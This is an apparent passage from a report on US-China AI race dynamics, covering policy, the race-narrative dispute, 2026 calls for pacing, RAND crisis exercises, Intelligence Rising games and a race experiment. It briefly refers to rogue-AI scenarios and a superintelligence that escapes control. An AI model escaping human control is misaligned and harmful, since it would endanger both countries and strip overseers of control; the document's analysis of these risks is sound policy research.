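Whether the lag would shrink as progress sped up depends on how advances spread. A follower whose AI systems do research could rediscover the leader's methods much faster, and copying a stolen file takes no longer when it contains a better model. But people would still need months to change jobs, recruit a spy or build a data centre. If a leader stopped publishing and selling its best models, a follower would have to rely more on these slower routes and on its own research, for which it would have less hardware. The lag would then be less likely to shrink tenfold, and the leader's advantage would be between those in the bottom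 two rows.

### Two companies and one kind of discovery

Some AI discoveries are hard to keep to one developer. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone found them. They don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

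Both discoveries came within "recent months". Academics took just over three years to rediscover public-key cryptography and at least 14 to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. If Anthropic had found the weaknesses first and kept them perfectly secret, OpenAI would apparently still have found some soon afterwards.

It is unclear how soon, because the companies are also withholding the exact dates. They do not say whether they found the same weaknesses either. Anthropic and OpenAI are also much more alike than the United States and China: they have access to similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and have models of nearly equal ability. The case is good evidence that two leading companies can make similar discoveries at about the same time, but it does not show that a rival state has made them.

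Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She therefore supports caution in disclosing weaknesses but opposes slowing research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. Her company sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument fits the history of public-key cryptography, but this discovery apparently needed very capable AI, and rivals' AI is still some months behind.

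A rough estimate shows why those months matter. Suppose that unreleased American models are three months ahead of the public ones (a figure invented for illustration), and that Chinese models are three to seven months behind those public models. A Chinese developer would then have a model able to find the weaknesses six to ten months after the Americans found them, which could be around the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own deadlines for adopting the new standards to the first half of 2027. On these numbers, they would finish at about the time a rival caught up, and slower organizations would finish later.

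The announcement may itself help rivals, because they now know that such weaknesses exist and that today's AI methods can find them. It also gives defenders a reason to hurry, and each organization that moves to the new standards makes the secret less valuable. But a government that has been recording encrypted traffic could still read some of those old messages once it found the weaknesses, even if everyone had changed systems by then.

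## How governments behave, and how players behave in simulated races

A government racing to superintelligence would give up other things to get there first, such as export sales, safety checks or its companies' independence. The short gap between American and Chinese AI models does not by itself show that the two governments are racing, because companies in every industry try to match each other's products, and governments often help them.

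People often use "AI race" to mean something other than an arms race. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a contest for military supremacy from one for economic supremacy. The economic contest is more like competing for oil than building nuclear weapons. A government seeking economic supremacy has a reason to sell its best systems abroad instead of keeping them to itself, as it would if it sought military supremacy.

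### American policy

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, but the commission can only advise Congress. Private companies, not a government laboratory, have built all the leading American models.

Under President Biden, some senior officials thought in terms of a race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist who has studied the subject with academic colleagues, reports that these officials expected AGI soon, thought it might arrive suddenly, and believed that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. This belief was partly why the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

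President Trump's officials kept the language of a race but often meant something different by it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, another adviser, said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and its first line describes a race for "global dominance". Its main measures toward that goal are getting other countries to use American AI, removing regulations, speeding up construction and having the government, especially the Department of Defense, buy more AI.

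The same administration let Nvidia resume selling some of its chips to China, which angered many national security experts (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip restrictions as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. Selling good chips to a main rival would make more sense for a government that wanted market share than for one that expected chips to decide who controls the world.

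Trump's statements fit either goal. In 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, but he did not say what the winner would gain.

The Department of Defense's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, more than a hundred times the 2024 request. The US government, by contrast, paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project and owned the result.

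In June 2026 the government began taking more control over that result. An executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these steps as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

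These steps are hard to interpret, because a government would want to keep the best models out of foreign hands whether it saw AI as a decisive weapon or was only worried about hackers. The steps also restrict the release of models, not their development, so a company can build the next model as fast as before.

### Chinese policy

In 2017 China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans have feared losing a race since then. China's more recent plans are less ambitious about AGI than many Americans assume. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring "development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI is closer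 to "general-purpose AI", and China's main economic planning body compares the technology to steam engines, electricity and the internet. Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a technology widely, which would support this policy.

China's government spends money on AI. In January 2025, for example, it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). But it has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state programme to build AGI would probably need.

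Some Chinese companies have much more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and set out a three-stage path to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to help them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them.

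Transformer points out that Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison understates the Chinese effort, since Alibaba said in 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. That is still well below what the largest American companies spend. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Several prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think an AI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

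China has supported international rules for AI. In July 2025, days after the American action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account of a September 2026 meeting, President Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. These proposals are weak evidence about China's intentions, because they are easy to make and a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader.

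There are at least three explanations for China's conduct, and they have different implications:

- China may expect to copy whatever the United States builds within months. In the RAND model, a country in that position has little reason to hurry. Its restraint might end if the United States found a way to stop the copying.
- It may lack the chips for an all-out effort. In that case it might start racing once it could make enough of them.
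- It may be racing in secret. This is hard to rule out completely, but a large programme would need chips, electricity and researchers, and China's best companies publish many of their methods and model weights.

The first two explanations fit the public evidence better than the third. They also suggest that China's present restraint is a poor guide to what it would do if the gap widened.

### The dispute over whether there is a race

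Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

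Part of his case concerns who benefits from the race story. Transformer, whose article draws on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had large military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the "AI War". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

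A company can profit from a true claim, so this evidence shows only that we should not take the companies' word for it. The lack of matching evidence from China is the stronger part of the case. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

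Other researchers do see a race. According to the summary of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the race to develop AGI, particularly between the United States and China, will probably intensify. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits hold these races back.

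Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of the word "race". Ferguson and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both accept that American companies are racing to build AGI, that Chinese companies are following closely, and that both governments want their own companies to do well. They would still disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. An expert panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) took a middle position, holding that American strategy has to take China into account but warning against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

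Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that the AI race has a finish line. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his argument that Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow soon after an American company built superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Wang would rather the United States built more power stations and helped its workers and companies use AI. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that how much coming first matters depends on the political situation. Getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. A race to superintelligence would therefore be more urgent if the United States and China were already in a struggle for survival.

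### How belief in a race can start one

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing can cause the rival to race. In the RAND coordination game with B = 6, a country does best to stay cautious only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. If the American and Chinese governments are each 90% confident, both stay cautious. But if lobbyists reduce the American government's confidence to 70%, the United States accelerates, even though nothing has changed in China. China notices and accelerates too, and American officials conclude that the lobbyists were right, although China was only responding to the United States.

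Something like the last step happened with the hydrogen bomb, when Stalin approved a programme within weeks of Truman announcing the American one. Germany, by contrast, did not respond to the American atomic bomb programme because it did not know about it. Today's American statements about winning the race are public, so Chinese officials can read them.

The clearest evidence that the statements have an effect in China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the United States published its 2025 action plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a wider "snowball effect", in which the United States tightens its restrictions on China's access to technology and China looks for ways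 to put pressure on the United States in return, possibly over Taiwan.

People who favour racing often argue that China would race whatever the United States did. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that this claim is more common than the argument that the United States should race even if that provokes China. If the claim is true, American restraint gains nothing.

China's conduct so far gives limited support to both sides. When China published its five-year plan in March 2026, Americans had been talking loudly about a race for well over a year, yet the plan had only a cautious line about general AI. This counts against the claim that China was bound to race, but it also suggests that American rhetoric alone is not enough to provoke a race, at least while Chinese officials see AI as something like electricity. A visible American government programme, or an obvious intelligence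 explosion, might have a much stronger effect.

### Moves towards restraint in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate halt, which makes sense if the main obstacle is that countries cannot check what the others are doing.

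In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. This was a considerable change for Amodei, who had argued in 2024 that the United States and its allies should advance quickly and keep chips from their rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would make leading companies assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

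If the public lead over China is three to seven months, a single wait of two to three months under this proposal could use up most of a three-month lead or less than half of a seven-month one. Several waits could use up all of it. These estimates overstate the loss if American companies have much stronger models in private, or if Chinese companies depend on copying American models and would therefore slow down too. Still, an American law would be much easier to defend politically if China adopted a similar one.

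Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. The objection has some force, because a company like Anthropic can afford evaluators and legal work that a small rival cannot. But rules that apply only to the strongest models would mostly burden the companies asking for them, and the objection does not address whether those models are dangerous. Sacks infers companies' motives from what they would gain, as Ó hÉigeartaigh does in criticizing the race story.

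Trump played down the September calls for a slowdown, but later that month he and Xi agreed to hold talks. According to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November 2026. They will also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

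The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

The announcement contains no limit on AI development and no inspections, so it does not change either country's incentive to build faster. The incident channel could have a narrower use. If a Chinese data centre failed mysteriously, for example, Chinese officials might suspect American sabotage, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation if they believed it.

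### American officials in a simulated crisis

No government has yet had to respond to the arrival of AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. RAND has run two-hour exercises in which participants play senior American officials in a crisis. Girven, who helps to lead this work, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has since put the total in the hundreds. Many of the scenarios are about other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs about rogue AI, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten about a virus designed with AI.

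The scenario closest to a race is "Two Moonshots". In its first part, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs.

Participants' choices depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Many wanted the government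 to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

This supports the idea that belief in a decisive advantage pushes officials towards racing, whether or not the belief is true. But the participants brought their beliefs with them, so the exercises cannot show that the beliefs caused the choices. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect a decisive advantage and prefer an aggressive response. The exercises also cannot show whether China would start such a programme, because that was a premise of the scenario. Girven describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

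### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Players of the simulation game Intelligence Rising can create the race themselves. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the United States, China and two technology companies.

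A turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policies, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides how to divide its AI research. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Research unlocks more advanced AI until, near the end, a team can build a system roughly equivalent to AGI. A final roll determines whether the system is safe, with better odds if the players have invested in safety.

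Gruetzemacher and colleagues seldom give exact counts, but they do describe how common each kind of behaviour was.

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Governments raced through companies that they supported | Most games |
| Governments competed directly, usually after taking over companies or forming partnerships with them | A large minority |
| Players stole model weights or secret methods | Among the most common events in all the games |
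| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of recent games |
| Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together | A few games, and usually at least one team cheated |
| A team delayed using its most advanced AI because of safety concerns | Never |

In the simulated races, several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, partly because of theft, so a single winner was less common than many people would expect. Even when leads were short, a side that feared losing sometimes attacked in the last turn. Players did better when they recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict checks. Some also paused before reaching AGI, which often led to a better ending.

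The last row of the table is the most striking result, because many players already knew about AI safety concerns and the facilitator nearly always offered the team a chance to wait. But the games were nothing like independent samples of how real governments behave. If they had been, zero delays in about 40 games would suggest that governments would wait less than about 7% of the time. The games all had the same rules and the same three facilitators, who had also designed the game and later wrote the paper. The facilitators based their conclusions partly on memory, since they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

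The rules also encourage racing. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and let companies get ahead unless governments acted early. Teams had victory conditions. In games with a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it wanted to cheat, which made cheating an obvious option. The game also ends after a few hours, so players don't have to live with the consequences as real governments would. In the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, fear of later punishment can keep both countries cautious, but a player in the last turn of a simulation has no later punishment to fear.

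The players were not representative either. Most were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and none of the games took place in China. Those who played China usually took safety seriously and worked closely with Chinese companies. Their behavior reflects how Western players imagine China, and is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would act.

Role-play is more useful for finding possibilities than for measuring how likely they are. For instance, a planner who had assumed a treaty would hold could learn from these games how a team might secretly break it and which checks would have caught the team. The secret sabotage Abecassis saw in his own exercises is useful in the same way. A plausible failure may be worth knowing about even if it happened in only one game.

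### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments can measure behaviour more precisely because every player faces the same simple choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people raced each other, repeatedly choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid better, but it was risky for the player who chose it. The researchers varied the maximum risk.

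Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of maximum risk, even 90%. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This matches several of the game-theory models, in which the laggard has the strongest motive to gamble. Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe again after both had chosen it in the previous round, which suggests that a race could continue once started because each player's risky choice makes the other's next one more likely.

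Players' earlier choices affected who fell behind, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who falls behind. The risk that the researchers varied also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger both countries. In the models, that shared danger is the main reason for both rivals to hold back. Governments also have advisers, can negotiate, and would have years to think about a choice that the participants made in minutes. They would have far more to lose than any participant, which could make them more careful or more desperate not to come second.
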